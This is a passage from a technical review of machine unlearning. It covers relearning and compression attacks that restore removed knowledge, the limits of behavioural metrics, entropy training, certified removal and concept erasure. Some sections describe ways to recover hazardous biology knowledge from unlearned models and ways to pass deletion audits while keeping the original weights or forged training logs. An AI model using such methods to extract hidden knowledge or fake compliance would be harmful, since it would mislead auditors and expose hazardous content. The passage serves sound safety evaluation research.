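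But a prefix's capacity doesn't show what information it contains. Łucki and colleagues optimised the prefix on only six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. To show that prefixes can supply answers, Feng and colleagues optimised one on a model that had memorised the test set, and it raised the accuracy of an ordinary copy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix may have carried answers from the model that had memorised them, or it may have helped the ordinary copy use knowledge already in its weights. Fine-tuning can add far more information than a 100-token prefix, so in retraining tests the source of the data matters more than the capacity.

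### Letters and answers

A retrained model may also recover the right multiple-choice letter without recovering the fact. Feng and colleagues scored retrained models on WMDP's biology questions by which letter the model rated most probable, and separately by which answer text it rated most probable. Retraining restored the original model's accuracy on the letters but not on the texts, especially for NPO. The difference was even larger with the prompt prefix, where accuracy was 53.9% on letters and 26.3% when the model had to write the answer itself. Hu and colleagues likewise found that retraining an RMU model easily restored its multiple-choice answers but not its sentence completions.

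The 2026 tests on Llama 3 models included a check of whether a model's explanation supported its recovered answer. The check used small samples of questions on which the model had switched to the right letter after an intervention on its activations. The explanation supported the letter in only 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for a variant of it. In the other cases, it contradicted the letter or gave no support for it. A smaller check after retraining showed a similar pattern.

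Unlearned models explain their answers badly in general, so these percentages need a baseline. On questions the same models had answered correctly all along, the explanation supported the letter in 63% and 60% of cases. Compared with those answers, the recovered ones look more genuine than 40% to 47% suggests, though still less genuine than the baseline. Multiple-choice accuracy therefore overstates what these tests recovered for someone who wants usable instructions. A correct letter is still evidence that the weights hold the answer, provided the model couldn't have found it from patterns in the options.

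### Quantization and pruning

Compression changes the weights without any training data. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so the model fits on cheaper hardware. For example, 4-bit quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 values. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. Developers and users routinely do both for reasons unrelated to unlearning.

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Zhiwei Zhang and others that quantization alone can restore unlearned knowledge in language models. A later replication used TOFU and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, and extended the test to pruning. The table gives the average probability of the true answers about forgotten authors, which was 0.992 before unlearning and 0.104 for the retrained reference.

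| Method | Unlearned | 8-bit | 4-bit | 20% pruned | 30% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.672 | 0.979 | 0.938 |
| SimNPO | 0.088 | 0.096 | 0.210 | 0.333 | 0.935 |
| RMU | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.649 | 0.963 | 0.940 |

All three unlearned models start below the reference, so they would pass a test based on this probability. Storing the weights in 8 bits hardly changes the probability. At 4 bits, the gradient-difference and RMU models recover about two thirds of the original probability, and after 30% pruning all three models recover nearly all of it. Their general performance doesn't suffer much, and pruning improves it for the gradient-difference model. Someone who compressed the model to save memory might bring the answers back without noticing.

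Feng and colleagues' main objection doesn't apply to this evidence. Compression computes new weights from the old ones alone, so by the data processing inequality it can't add information about the authors, and anything the compressed model reveals about them was already in the unlearned weights.

Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that unlearning changes each weight of a large language model so little that the old and new weights can round to the same value. Suppose unlearning moves a weight by 0.00005 and the permitted values are 0.005 apart. Rounding then gives the same value as before unlearning about 99% of the time. In the replication, SimNPO changed the weights about twice as much as gradient difference and over three times as much as RMU, and it resisted 4-bit quantization best, which fits this account. But the account seems incomplete, because the 1% of weights that round to a different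 value move by a full 0.005, a hundred times as far as unlearning moved them, so the average change stays the same.

Pruning can recover knowledge because setting the smallest weights to zero removes much of what unlearning did and leaves most of the original network alone. In one kind of weight matrix, 76% of the weights that gradient difference had changed the most were among the smallest tenth.

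Quantization affected image classifiers differently. When Siddiqui and colleagues quantized several unlearned networks, accuracy on the forgotten images stayed at its post-unlearning level until the precision got close to 8 bits, when overall performance collapsed. Retraining did recover the forgotten images in the same kind of network, so passing one of these tests is weak evidence of passing the other.

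### Which weight changes resist recovery

Small image classifiers also let researchers compare every method with a retrained reference. Siddiqui and colleagues took ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and made them forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. They chose unusual pictures because a network will classify a typical aeroplane photo correctly even if it was not trained on that photo. The retrained reference recognised just under half of the unusual pictures.

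After unlearning, several methods matched that figure. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the networks further on only the retain set. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% for SCRUB, for random relabelling and for Circuit Breakers, which pushes a model's activations on forget-set data away from their original values. The reference had the same further training and its accuracy did not change, so the retain set can't have taught the networks those pictures. Recovery was somewhat weaker when new pictures replaced the retain set, so the original training data seems to be especially effective.

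Siddiqui and colleagues looked for properties of the weights that predict which unlearning methods resist this. One is the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights, and the other is whether accuracy drops along that line. To measure the drop, they mixed the two sets of weights in different proportions and tested each mixture. If every mixture works well, the two networks are in effect versions of the same solution. Mixtures of the original network and the one unlearned with SCRUB all worked well, but mixtures of the original and the retrained reference performed badly.

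Both properties correlated with resistance to relearning, but distance predicted it better. The researchers designed one method to create a drop along the line without moving the weights far, and it resisted relearning less than methods that moved them further. One of the most resistant methods adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the network by training on the retain set. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, which moves a network of 11 million weights by about 0.02 × √11,000,000, or 66 units. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images.

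*Distance Is Not Enough* compared 30 unlearned language models and found only a weak link between distance and recovery. The two results are compatible if noise and similar methods move the weights much further than ordinary unlearning does, because a relationship that is clear over a wide range of distances can almost disappear within a narrow one.

### The missing test on entropy-maximised models

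The compression tests and the language-model experiments by Deeb and Roger, Łucki and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues show that low accuracy, refusals and gibberish can all hide knowledge that is still in the weights. None of them used a model trained to maximise its output entropy, so the same conclusion about a model with uniform outputs is an inference from similar cases.

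The closest case is random relabelling in Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers. Their version gives each forgotten picture a new random label at every step, which they describe as analogous to training towards a uniform distribution. The average loss over ten equally likely labels, −(1/10) Σ log pⱼ, is smallest when every class has a probability of 10%, as for an entropy-maximising loss. Networks trained this way were among the easiest to restore. However, they still classified about half of the forgotten pictures correctly after unlearning, compared with the 10% expected from guessing, so training probably hadn't made their outputs uniform.

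Two methods for language models, BLADE and TAR, include an entropy term in their training. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report that their method, BLADE, is vulnerable to relearning. Deeb and Roger note that TAR's developers found it vulnerable to fine-tuning that trains only a small number of parameters. When Siddiqui and colleagues applied TAR to image classifiers that had already undergone unlearning, it added no resistance.

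A direct test would take a language model whose outputs are close to uniform on every forbidden question, retrain it on some of the facts, and measure its accuracy on other, independent facts. It would need to report output entropy before retraining and accuracy afterwards, and include a control model that had never learned the facts.

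## How well behavioural metrics track retained knowledge

Developers usually judge an unlearned model by scores computed from its outputs, because these take little compute and don't require a retrained model for comparison. Such scores can't certify that knowledge is gone, but they can be evidence. The strength of that evidence is measured by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if the knowledge is gone divided by its probability if the knowledge is still there. Multiplying the odds that the knowledge is gone by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, while a ratio of 10 turns even odds into 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

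### Entropy before anyone trains for it

The strongest case for entropy comes from *What Should LLMs Forget*. The researchers took 50 questions about real facts and had GPT-5.5 write 50 in the same format about made-up facts. They then compared a language model's output distributions on the two sets at the answer tokens. The table shows four of the five statistics they tried. Separation is the average difference in a statistic between real and made-up facts, divided by the standard deviation of that difference.

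| Statistic | Real facts | Made-up facts | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 1.42 | 3.96 | 1.94 |
| Total probability of the top five tokens | 0.89 | 0.51 | 1.94 |
| Rényi entropy, a variant that gives likely tokens more weight | 0.79 | 2.47 | 1.63 |
| Probability of the top token | 0.68 | 0.25 | 1.51 |

If the differences follow a normal curve, a made-up fact has higher entropy than a real one in about 97% of pairs. The paper ranks entropy first, although the top-five probability separates real facts from made-up ones equally well.

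As with TOFU's retrained reference, the output distribution isn't close to uniform when the model doesn't know the answer. An entropy of 3.96 nats corresponds to an even spread over about 52 tokens, compared with about 4 for the real facts. The maximum for this vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens is 11.8 nats.

### Entropy after training

Suppose the entropies are normally distributed with these averages and the reported standard deviations, about 0.89 for real facts and 0.83 for made-up ones. If nobody has altered the model, an entropy of 4 nats on a question is then about 69 times as likely when the model doesn't know the answer as when it does. That would raise a 50% prior probability that it doesn't know the answer to 98.6%.

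Now suppose a developer trains the model to be uncertain about that question and stops when the entropy reaches 4 nats. The entropy will then be 4 nats whether training erased the fact or left it in the weights and blocked it from reaching the output. A reading of 4 nats has probability 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the measurement leaves even odds unchanged. The factor of 69 came from a comparison with models that knew the answer and had not been trained to hide it.

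The ratio may differ a little from 1. If training reached its target in 95% of runs that would erase the fact and 90% of runs that would hide it, the ratio would be 1.06, and a 50% probability that the fact was erased would rise to 51%. Nobody has measured these rates. Hiding a fact may take smaller changes to the weights than erasing it, in which case the ratio could be below 1.

Pushing the entropy higher doesn't help show that the knowledge is gone. The maximum of 11.8 nats is more than nine standard deviations above the average for made-up facts, so ordinary ignorance would almost never produce it. An entropy that high is good evidence that the model was trained to be uncertain, which the developer already knew.

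*What Should LLMs Forget* trains models with an entropy term and reports higher entropy on forgotten facts than existing methods produce. It scores how much of the true answer's wording the models still give on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Direct questions | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 70.3 | 74.7 |
| NPO (no entropy term) | 22.9 | 33.0 |
| Entropy term, version 1 | 13.5 | 32.5 |
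| Entropy term, version 2 | 11.2 | 34.0 |

The entropy-trained models revealed less than the NPO model under direct questioning, but about as much under adversarial questioning. The entropy term first lowered the adversarial score from 39.0 to 26.8 in one version and from 36.2 to 31.5 in the other, but a later step that protects the knowledge the model is meant to keep reversed about half of each drop. Without a comparison model that never learned these facts, it's unclear how much of a score around 33 reflects remaining knowledge and how much reflects wording that any model would produce.

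Low entropy isn't a dependable sign of retained knowledge either. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) measured how unlearning changed several output statistics on forgotten and retained examples. It reports the AUC, the probability that a random forgotten example has a larger change than a random retained one. For unlearning by gradient difference, the AUC was 1.0 for the fall in the true answer's probability and 0.0 for the rise in entropy. The true answer's probability fell more on every forgotten example than on any retained one, yet entropy rose less.

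### Testing a metric on models with known histories

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the metrics themselves. It uses versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and the target knowledge is TOFU's 400 questions and answers about a tenth of its invented authors.

The *faithfulness* test uses 30 models trained on the target knowledge and 30 trained on similar data without it. The training texts include questions, biographies and paraphrases, so a metric can't do well just by detecting one exact wording. A metric's faithfulness score is its AUC, the probability that a random model with the knowledge scores higher on the metric than a random model without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

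To test *robustness*, they take unlearned models that a metric has classed as successful and that kept at least 80% of their general performance. They test each metric after compressing models to 4 bits per weight and after retraining them on the forget set, with a reference that never saw that set as the control. The relearning score is

(change in the reference's score) / (change in the unlearned model's score)

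with a maximum of 1. If the unlearned model improves much faster than the reference, it probably still had some of the knowledge, and the metric was wrong to pass it.

ROUGE scored 0.79 for faithfulness, 0.93 for quantization robustness and 0.48 for relearning robustness. A relearning score of 0.48 means that an unlearned model improves about twice as fast as the reference.

Dorna and colleagues combine each metric's evaluation scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. They do this because a metric that gave every model the same score would be perfectly robust but could not show which models retain the knowledge.

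High faithfulness has the same limitation as the entropy result. The 30 knowledgeable models had learned the facts and had not then been trained to stop giving the answers. Faithfulness therefore measures how well a metric distinguishes knowledge from ignorance, but not how well it does so when the knowledge is hidden. The relearning test uses unlearned models, but nobody knows for certain which of them have kept the facts.

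### Twenty metrics and 150 unlearned models

In May 2026, Lee and colleagues extended the comparison to 20 metrics and 150 models unlearned by eight methods. They also changed the robustness formulas. Compression can damage a model's writing and lower its score whatever it knows, and the older formula ignored such drops. The new relearning score is

1 − |Δᵤ − Δᵣ| / (|Δᵤ| + |Δᵣ|)

where Δᵤ and Δᵣ are the changes in the unlearned model and the reference. It falls whenever the two changes differ, in either direction.

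| Metric | Based on | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Ratio | Outputs | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 |
| Extraction Strength | Outputs | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 |
| Probability of the true answer | Outputs | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.642 |
| ROUGE | Outputs | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 |
| Unlearning Depth Score | Activations | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 |
| Logit lens | Activations | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 |
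| Similarity to the reference (CKA) | Activations | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 |

Truth Ratio compares the probability of the right answer with that of wrong ones. Extraction Strength is the share of the answer that a model can complete word for word given the beginning. If a model needs the first 15 tokens of a 20-token answer to complete the rest correctly, its Extraction Strength is 0.25. The Unlearning Depth Score is Lee and colleagues' own metric, based on activation patching.

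Truth Ratio is the most faithful of the output metrics but among the least reliable under relearning. If both models' scores rise, a relearning score of 0.234 means that one rose about 7.5 times as much as the other. The factor is 1.6 at 0.770 and 1.2 at 0.900. These factors are only a guide, because the published values are averages over many models. A good Truth Ratio after unlearning is therefore weaker evidence of what retraining would bring back than a good Extraction Strength is.

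The two best metrics overall both use activations, but so does CKA, which came last.

Small differences in faithfulness may be due to chance. With 30 models in each group, an AUC near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.03, so Truth Ratio and the Unlearning Depth Score are hard to separate on this test. Another metric, Exact Memorization, had a faithfulness of 0.90 in the 2025 study and 0.82 in the 2026 study, although both used the same forget set and Llama models of the same size.

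Neither comparison includes output entropy as a metric, but the scores of an exactly uniform model can be calculated. Such a model assigns every token the same probability, so right and wrong answers are equally likely per token and the Truth Ratio is 0.5. The average probability per token of the true answer is 1 divided by the vocabulary size. Both values are the same whether or not the weights contain the facts, so adding more output metrics on the same text provides no further evidence.

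The comparisons also used small models that learned about invented authors through fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues checked that their own score gives sensible results on models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but compared the 20 metrics only at 1 billion. The rankings may not hold for hazardous knowledge, which models learn in pretraining.

### Rankings in other settings

A metric that works well in one setting may not work well in another. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, ran the same kind of test on a 7-billion-parameter model that takes both images and text. The best of their 13 metrics was BLEU, a simple measure of word overlap. Truth Ratio's faithfulness was lower than in the text-only study, at 0.814, but its robustness to relearning was higher, at 0.992 compared with 0.234. ROUGE was among the least robust metrics under relearning in the text-only study and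 among the most robust in this one, at 0.964. The cause is unclear because the model, the data and possibly the exact formulas differ between the studies. Even so, a developer can't assume that a metric validated on TOFU will be reliable for knowledge about pathogens.

The meaning of a model's accuracy on forgotten questions depends on how much unlearning has damaged the model. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, compared 234 unlearned image-and-text models with reference models trained only on the retain set. Among models that still answered at least 70% of the retained questions correctly, lower accuracy on forgotten questions usually meant scores closer to the reference's. Among more severely damaged models, accuracy on forgotten questions fell below the reference's, and ranking methods by lowest accuracy reversed their order of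 closeness to the reference.

Of the 170 less damaged models, 78% moved closer to the reference in accuracy, but 94% moved further from it in their activations. Matching a reference's scores is therefore weak evidence of matching it internally, although the difference in activations may not contain the forgotten facts. Changing the order of the answer options gave a more direct sign of retention, as the unlearned models then answered 25% of the forgotten science questions, compared with 6% for the reference.

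Khan and colleagues also found that a faulty test can produce misleading results before unlearning begins. One popular benchmark has 4,377 entries but only 1,175 different questions, so a random split leaves about half of the questions to be forgotten also in the retain set.

### Passing an audit with the original weights

Tiwary and colleagues want a provider to have evidence that it honoured a deletion request. Their audit compares the original model with the unlearned one. For each answer, it computes the gap

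G = average over tokens of [log p(original) − log p(unlearned)]

and the audit score is the AUC with which G separates forgotten examples from retained ones. A score of 1 means that every forgotten answer lost more probability than every retained answer did.

Some unlearning methods score poorly on this audit, and GapWiden is meant to fix this. It trains the unlearned model further until G reaches 6 on the forgotten answers, which makes each token about 400 times less likely on average, while keeping G near zero on the retained answers. On TOFU with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised gradient ascent's audit score from 0.623 to 1.000. As with entropy, training directly for the measured quantity makes it weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because GapWiden can produce a large gap whether or not the facts are still in the weights.

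A gap that large also makes the model behave oddly on forgotten topics, which outsiders can notice. A second component, GapVeil, avoids this by not using the unlearned model's answers.

1. The *original* model drafts an answer to the user's question.
2. The system computes G for the draft, using both models.
3. If G is below a threshold, the user receives the draft.
4. Otherwise, the original model writes a new draft without the content words of the rejected ones. After three new drafts, the system returns the one with the smallest gap.

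The unlearned model only detects forbidden content, and every word the user reads comes from the original.

Tiwary and colleagues report that this system matches a retrained model on both audit and leakage scores for all eleven unlearning methods they tried. The leakage score measures whether someone who sees only the answers can tell which topics the provider removed. For the 8-billion-parameter model with a tenth of the authors to forget, the average leakage score rose from 0.753 to 0.993, where 1 is the retrained model's score. But the system needs the original weights, which have undergone no unlearning, so anyone who obtained them would have everything the provider had promised to delete.

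The leakage score of 0.993 also overstates the result. It treats an attacker who is wrong more often than chance as harmless, but that attacker could reverse every guess and be right more often than chance. Allowing for this, Tiwary and colleagues found that an attacker would still tell a forgotten topic from an unfamiliar one in about 61% to 65% of pairs.

The filter works fairly well on short facts. When asked for an award won by the invented author Ji-Yeon Park, the original model correctly gave the Seoul Leadership Literary Award, while the filtered system made up a Korean Financial Literacy Literary Prize. The filter did less well on a question about why another author writes in the French literature genre. The original model cited his appreciation of French culture, and the filtered system gave much the same reason, that he loved French literature. On news articles, where forgotten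 and retained material overlap, the filter also blocked many legitimate answers, and the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.569 to 0.380.

This may be a reasonable way for a company that hosts its model to limit what users can learn. Tiwary and colleagues assume that the weights stay confidential and warn that using the scheme on open-weight models would carry "severe privacy risks". Near-perfect audit and leakage scores don't show that knowledge is gone from the weights, because the scheme can achieve them while still running the original model.

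### How far each result should move a developer

The faithfulness scores give a rough upper limit on how much a pass should raise the odds that the knowledge is gone. If a metric's scores are normally distributed with equal spread in models with and without the knowledge, and the pass mark is halfway between the two averages, a pass multiplies those odds by about 4 for Extraction Strength, 7 for Truth Ratio and 10 for the Unlearning Depth Score.

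Deeb and Roger's retraining test recovered most of the pretrained answers after every unlearning method they tried, so a developer might start by assuming a 10% chance that unlearning removed the knowledge. A factor of 7 would raise this to 44%. But that factor comes from models that weren't trained to hide anything, and Truth Ratio's poor relearning score suggests that it shrinks a lot after unlearning. If the developer trained for the property the metric measures, the factor is close to 1 and the estimate stays near 10%. Passing several output metrics doesn't justify multiplying their factors, because the metrics all depend on the same probabilities.

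Passing a test with new wordings is some evidence that the knowledge is gone, since training didn't directly flatten the outputs for those wordings. Jang and colleagues used Hindi filler to expose retained knowledge in four ELM models, three of which had passed the tests with translations and rephrasings. If a model without the knowledge always passes and a model that retains it passes three times in four, a pass multiplies the odds that the knowledge is gone by 4/3, which raises a 10% probability to 13%. Four models unlearned by one method are a very small sample, and a search for the worst wording would be a harder test.

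Failing a test for removed knowledge can be much stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose a model that retains a person's date of birth, one of Allen-Zhu and Li's 67,200 possible dates, gives it half the time, while a model that doesn't know it guesses evenly among them. A single correct answer then multiplies the odds of retention by 33,600. Even over 1,000 such questions, a model that knew none of the answers would have only a 1.5% chance of getting at least one right. A correct answer to a four-option question multiplies the odds by at most 4, though ten in a row on independent questions could multiply them by about a million.

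## What can be guaranteed about removal

A certificate has to cover untried ways of extracting the knowledge from the weights, so it needs a proof rather than more tests. Researchers have proved several kinds of guarantee, which differ in what they cover, what they assume and how much achieving them damages the model.

### Certified uncertainty

The certificate closest to the claim about uniform outputs comes from Ashiq, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Uncertainty on Open-Weight Models for Test-Time Privacy in Image Recognition*. They worry about open-weight classifiers that make confident predictions from bad data. In their example, a compression error distorts a photo of someone's harmless birthmark, a health insurer runs the photo through a public skin-disease model, and the model's confident "melanoma" costs the person their cover. Their remedy is to train the classifier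 to give uniform outputs on a chosen set of protected images and normal outputs on the rest. The training minimises

θ · (divergence from uniform on protected images) + (1 − θ) · (ordinary loss on other images)

where θ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The weights that minimise this are the target. The certified version of the method takes one corrective step from the original weights towards the target, then adds random noise to hide the remaining error. For every set T of possible weights, the certificate requires

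Pr[released weights in T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[target weights in T] + δ

and the same with the two sides swapped. When ε and δ are near zero, nobody can tell the released weights from the target. (Strictly, the target needs the same noise, because noisy weights can't be close in this sense to a single fixed set of weights.)

So Ashiq and colleagues certify closeness to a target, and the outputs are uniform only as far as the target's are. They prove that the target's probabilities on protected images differ from uniform by at most

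√(2 · (1 − θ)/θ · n · ln K)

with n other images and K classes. Their experiments use θ = 0.75. For their training set of handwritten digits, with 48,900 other images and 10 classes, the bound is 274, although no probability can exceed its uniform value by more than 0.9. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.1, θ would have to leave accuracy less than one part in 20 million of the total weight.

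The measured outputs were much flatter than the bound requires, but not uniform. On CIFAR-10, the uncertified version of the method lowered a ResNet-50's average top probability on protected images from nearly 100% to 37%, compared with 10% for a uniform output. It also lowered test accuracy from 95.2% to 90.0%.

Ashiq and colleagues ran the certified version on a much simpler model, logistic regression on the digits, and acknowledge that its ε and δ are large. With their published settings and a δ of 0.00001, their formula gives an ε of about 10 billion, but their definition requires ε to be below 1. The formula also depends on constants that limit how fast the loss can change. Ashiq and colleagues follow common practice in certified unlearning by treating these constants as adjustable settings, and they suggest setting them all to 1, but the proof doesn't certify a particular network unless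 somebody checks that the constants hold for it.

Ashiq and colleagues tested attacks that slightly change a protected image to make the model more confident. They report that their method defends against these attacks better than ordinary training or retraining does, but they did not test probing activations or training the weights further. The method also deliberately keeps the model confident on similar images outside the protected set. A developer removing hazardous knowledge would want the model to be uncertain on similar inputs too, such as reworded versions of a hazardous question.

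The paper describes its method as "not an unlearning algorithm". Its proof that a uniform model exists sets the final layer's weights to zero, which makes every output uniform whatever the earlier layers contain.

A small ε would still remove some information about the protected images' labels, because the objective uses those images without their labels, not because the outputs are uniform. If the objective has a single lowest point, that point is the same whatever the labels were, so weights close to it can reveal little about them beyond what can be inferred from the other images. Yuan and colleagues' loss for language models wouldn't give the same benefit. The model receives the true answer as part of its input text, so the weights that minimise the loss can still depend on that answer.

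### Closeness to retraining

Certified removal, also called certified unlearning, uses the same kind of inequality but makes the retrained model the target. Guo and colleagues proposed a version in 2020, and Sekhari and colleagues another in 2021. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) gives the definition as

Pr[U(A(D), F) in T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D without F) in T] + δ

where A is the training procedure, U the unlearning procedure, D the full dataset and F the forget set. The inequality must hold for every set T of possible weights and every forget set.

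If the guarantee also holds with its two sides swapped, as in Ashiq and colleagues' version, it covers every reader with full access to the weights. Probing, prompting and further training are all computations on the released weights, so the data processing inequality applies to them. The table shows how often the best possible reader could be right when δ is zero. The last column applies when the retain set contains no clue to the World Health Organization's founding year.

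| ε | Unlearned or retrained? | 1948 or 1949? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 88.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.995% |

The limits in the last column are higher because the two possible models are each within ε of the same retrained model, so they can be up to 2ε apart. At an ε of 5, the guarantee is almost worthless for a single fact.

δ also has to be very small. Suppose a developer honestly retrains 99 times out of 100 and otherwise releases the original model unchanged. That procedure satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01.

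### Hiding the difference with noise

Most certificates of this kind bring the weights near the retrained ones and then add enough noise to cover the remaining gap. Golatkar and colleagues give a formula for this in their 2019 paper. If the gap is D and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction, then

KL divergence = D² / 2σ²

If a model has one weight, which is 5 after unlearning and would be 4 after retraining, then noise of standard deviation 10 makes the divergence 1² / (2 × 10²) = 0.005 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities of any event under the two distributions then differ by at most √(0.005 / 2) = 0.05. Someone guessing which of the two equally likely procedures produced the weight can beat chance by at most half of that, so they are right at most 52.5% of the time. The best strategy is to answer "unlearned" whenever the weight is above 4.5, which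 is right 52.0% of the time.

Noise this large makes the weight almost useless to the model, because about 95% of the time the released weight will lie between −15 and 25. Reducing the noise to a standard deviation of 1 would preserve more of the weight's usefulness, but an observer could then guess correctly 69% of the time.

With more weights, D is the distance over all of them, while σ applies to each one. If an unlearned language model were only 1 unit away from its retrained counterpart, the same guarantee would require adding noise of standard deviation 10 to each of its billions of weights, most of which are far smaller than 1.

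Golatkar and colleagues reduce the damage by adding more noise in directions where the weights can change without much effect on retained performance. They find these directions using Fisher information computed on the retained data. They choose the amount of noise by minimising the loss on the retained data plus λ times the divergence, where a larger λ favours more forgetting. On their test data, they could always remove more information by accepting a higher error rate.

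### Getting close enough in the first place

The less noise a developer can tolerate, the closer the weights must already be to the retrained ones. For some simple models, one calculation produces the retrained weights exactly. Suppose a model's only weight w minimises the sum of squared distances to the numbers 2, 4 and 9, which makes w their average, 5. To remove the 9, the developer divides the slope of the loss on the other two numbers, 2(5 − 2) + 2(5 − 4) = 8, by its curvature, 4, and subtracts the result from w. This gives w = 3, the average of 2 and 4. This calculation, called a Newton step, is exact whenever the loss is quadratic.

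Guo and colleagues extended the idea to strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Regularised logistic regression is a typical case. According to Golatkar and colleagues (2020), the Newton step is only approximate for these losses, but its error has a provable limit, and added noise can mask it. Deep networks don't have losses of this shape, so a small change in the training data can lead to very different final weights.

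The same paper works around this by splitting the network's weights into two sets. The core weights are trained in the ordinary way on data that will never need deleting. The user weights enter the network linearly and are trained on everything else with a quadratic loss, so that Newton steps apply. Setting all the user weights to zero removes every trace of the changeable data, because the core weights were never trained on it. This method achieved close to the usual accuracy on large image-recognition tasks. However, it requires deciding before training which data might need deleting, which is difficult when hazardous text is scattered through a web-sized corpus.

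Other certificates do not need the assumption about the loss's shape. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) limits the length of the original weights to a radius C₀, which also limits the distance between the trained model and a model that never saw the forget set. It then fine-tunes with noise, and one version also limits the size of each gradient. Every noisy step makes it harder to tell where the process started. After enough steps, a small term that depends on the learning rate and the gradient limit replaces most of the effect of C₀. The method requires heavy noise and enough fine-tuning to repair the model. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) addresses the case where the developer no longer has the original training data.

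### Linear concept erasure

A different kind of guarantee limits what can be predicted from activations. *LEACE* (2023) introduces least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which edits a layer's activations so that linear predictors can't use them to predict a chosen label, such as whether a biography describes a man or a woman.

The central theorem is that linear predictors of a label do no better than a constant prediction exactly when the average activation is the same for every label. Equal averages are sufficient because, for a convex loss such as squared error or cross-entropy, a linear predictor's expected loss on one label's examples is at least its loss on their average activation. If all labels share that average, always giving the prediction for it does at least as well. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. *Erasing the Wrong Thing*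 (2026) notes that, for a label with two values, this removes at most one direction once the activations are rescaled to have equal variance in all directions.

Readers outside this class can still succeed. The pair of activations that gave the year only when multiplied together already has equal averages, so LEACE would leave it unchanged.

Even the claim that no linear reader beats a constant guess is true only for convex losses. For example, an activation might always be 0 when the right answer is 1948, but when the right answer is 1949, be +1 three times in four and −3 the rest of the time. Both averages are zero, so a linear probe trained with cross-entropy does no better than a constant guess. Yet if the two years are equally common, someone who answers 1949 whenever the activation is above 0.5, and 1948 otherwise, is right 87.5% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the related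 point that some linear scores can still be informative when the averages are equal, if they are judged by how well they rank examples. The paper also distinguishes equal averages overall from equal averages within each group of examples. An activation could have equal averages overall but be higher for one answer on virology questions and lower for it on bacteriology questions, and a reader who knew the topic could use that difference.

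Erasing a concept can make a language model much worse at predicting text. The researchers erased part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer. LLaMA-7B's average loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model's loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 of a baseline that uses only token frequencies. Parts of speech matter to almost every sentence, so erasing a narrow topic might do less harm, but the researchers did not test one.

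On BERT, an older language model, the method reduced linear prediction of gender to chance but lowered accuracy at predicting a person's profession only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

The researchers doubt that anyone can extend the guarantee to all predictors without badly damaging the activations, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. Earlier attempts at nonlinear erasure blocked one family of nonlinear predictors but not others.

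LEACE has further gaps for hazardous knowledge. It needs a fixed list of labels, which suits the letters A to D better than free-form answers. It equalises averages over one collection of text, so questions in another language could have different averages. It also edits activations while the model runs, so someone with the weights can remove the edit or, if the developer has merged it into the weights, train the model further.

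### Auditing the procedure

A developer with a proof about an unlearning procedure must still convince others that it ran that procedure. Releasing the weights isn't enough, because training with or without a given set of data can produce the same weights, as Thudi and colleagues showed.

One idea is to publish a training log, as in a scheme called proof of learning. The trainer records intermediate versions of the model, along with the data and settings for each step. A verifier reruns the steps and checks that each result is close to the recorded one. The match can't be exact because different hardware rounds numbers differently. Thudi and colleagues show that a dishonest trainer can exploit this tolerance to fake unlearning without changing the model. The trainer replaces the batches in the log that contain forbidden data with clean ones, then presents the edited log as proof that the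 model never saw the forbidden data.

They conclude that an auditor needs both a reason to believe that the procedure removes the data's influence and evidence that the developer carried it out correctly. For that evidence, they suggest verifiable computation, in which a party proves that it ran a specific program.

Exact retraining is the easiest way to meet the first requirement. SISA reduces the computation this takes by splitting the data into separate parts, training a network on each and combining their predictions. A deletion request then requires retraining only one network. Thudi and colleagues note that this may still take too much computation for some developers.

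*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) agrees that definitions based on retraining are "generally not auditable", and instead proposes a criterion that an auditor can check from the model's outputs, without access to a retrained model. The criterion is a form of statistical independence, and the paper proves that, combined with good performance, it implies an approximate form of unlearning. But independence at the output doesn't by itself limit what the weights hold, as the model with two activations showed. Tiwary and colleagues' audit also relies on outputs and has the same limitation.

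### One model, two correct results

Another problem with inspecting the weights is that the right result of unlearning can depend on data that left no trace in them. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies procedures that receive only the trained model and the forget set.

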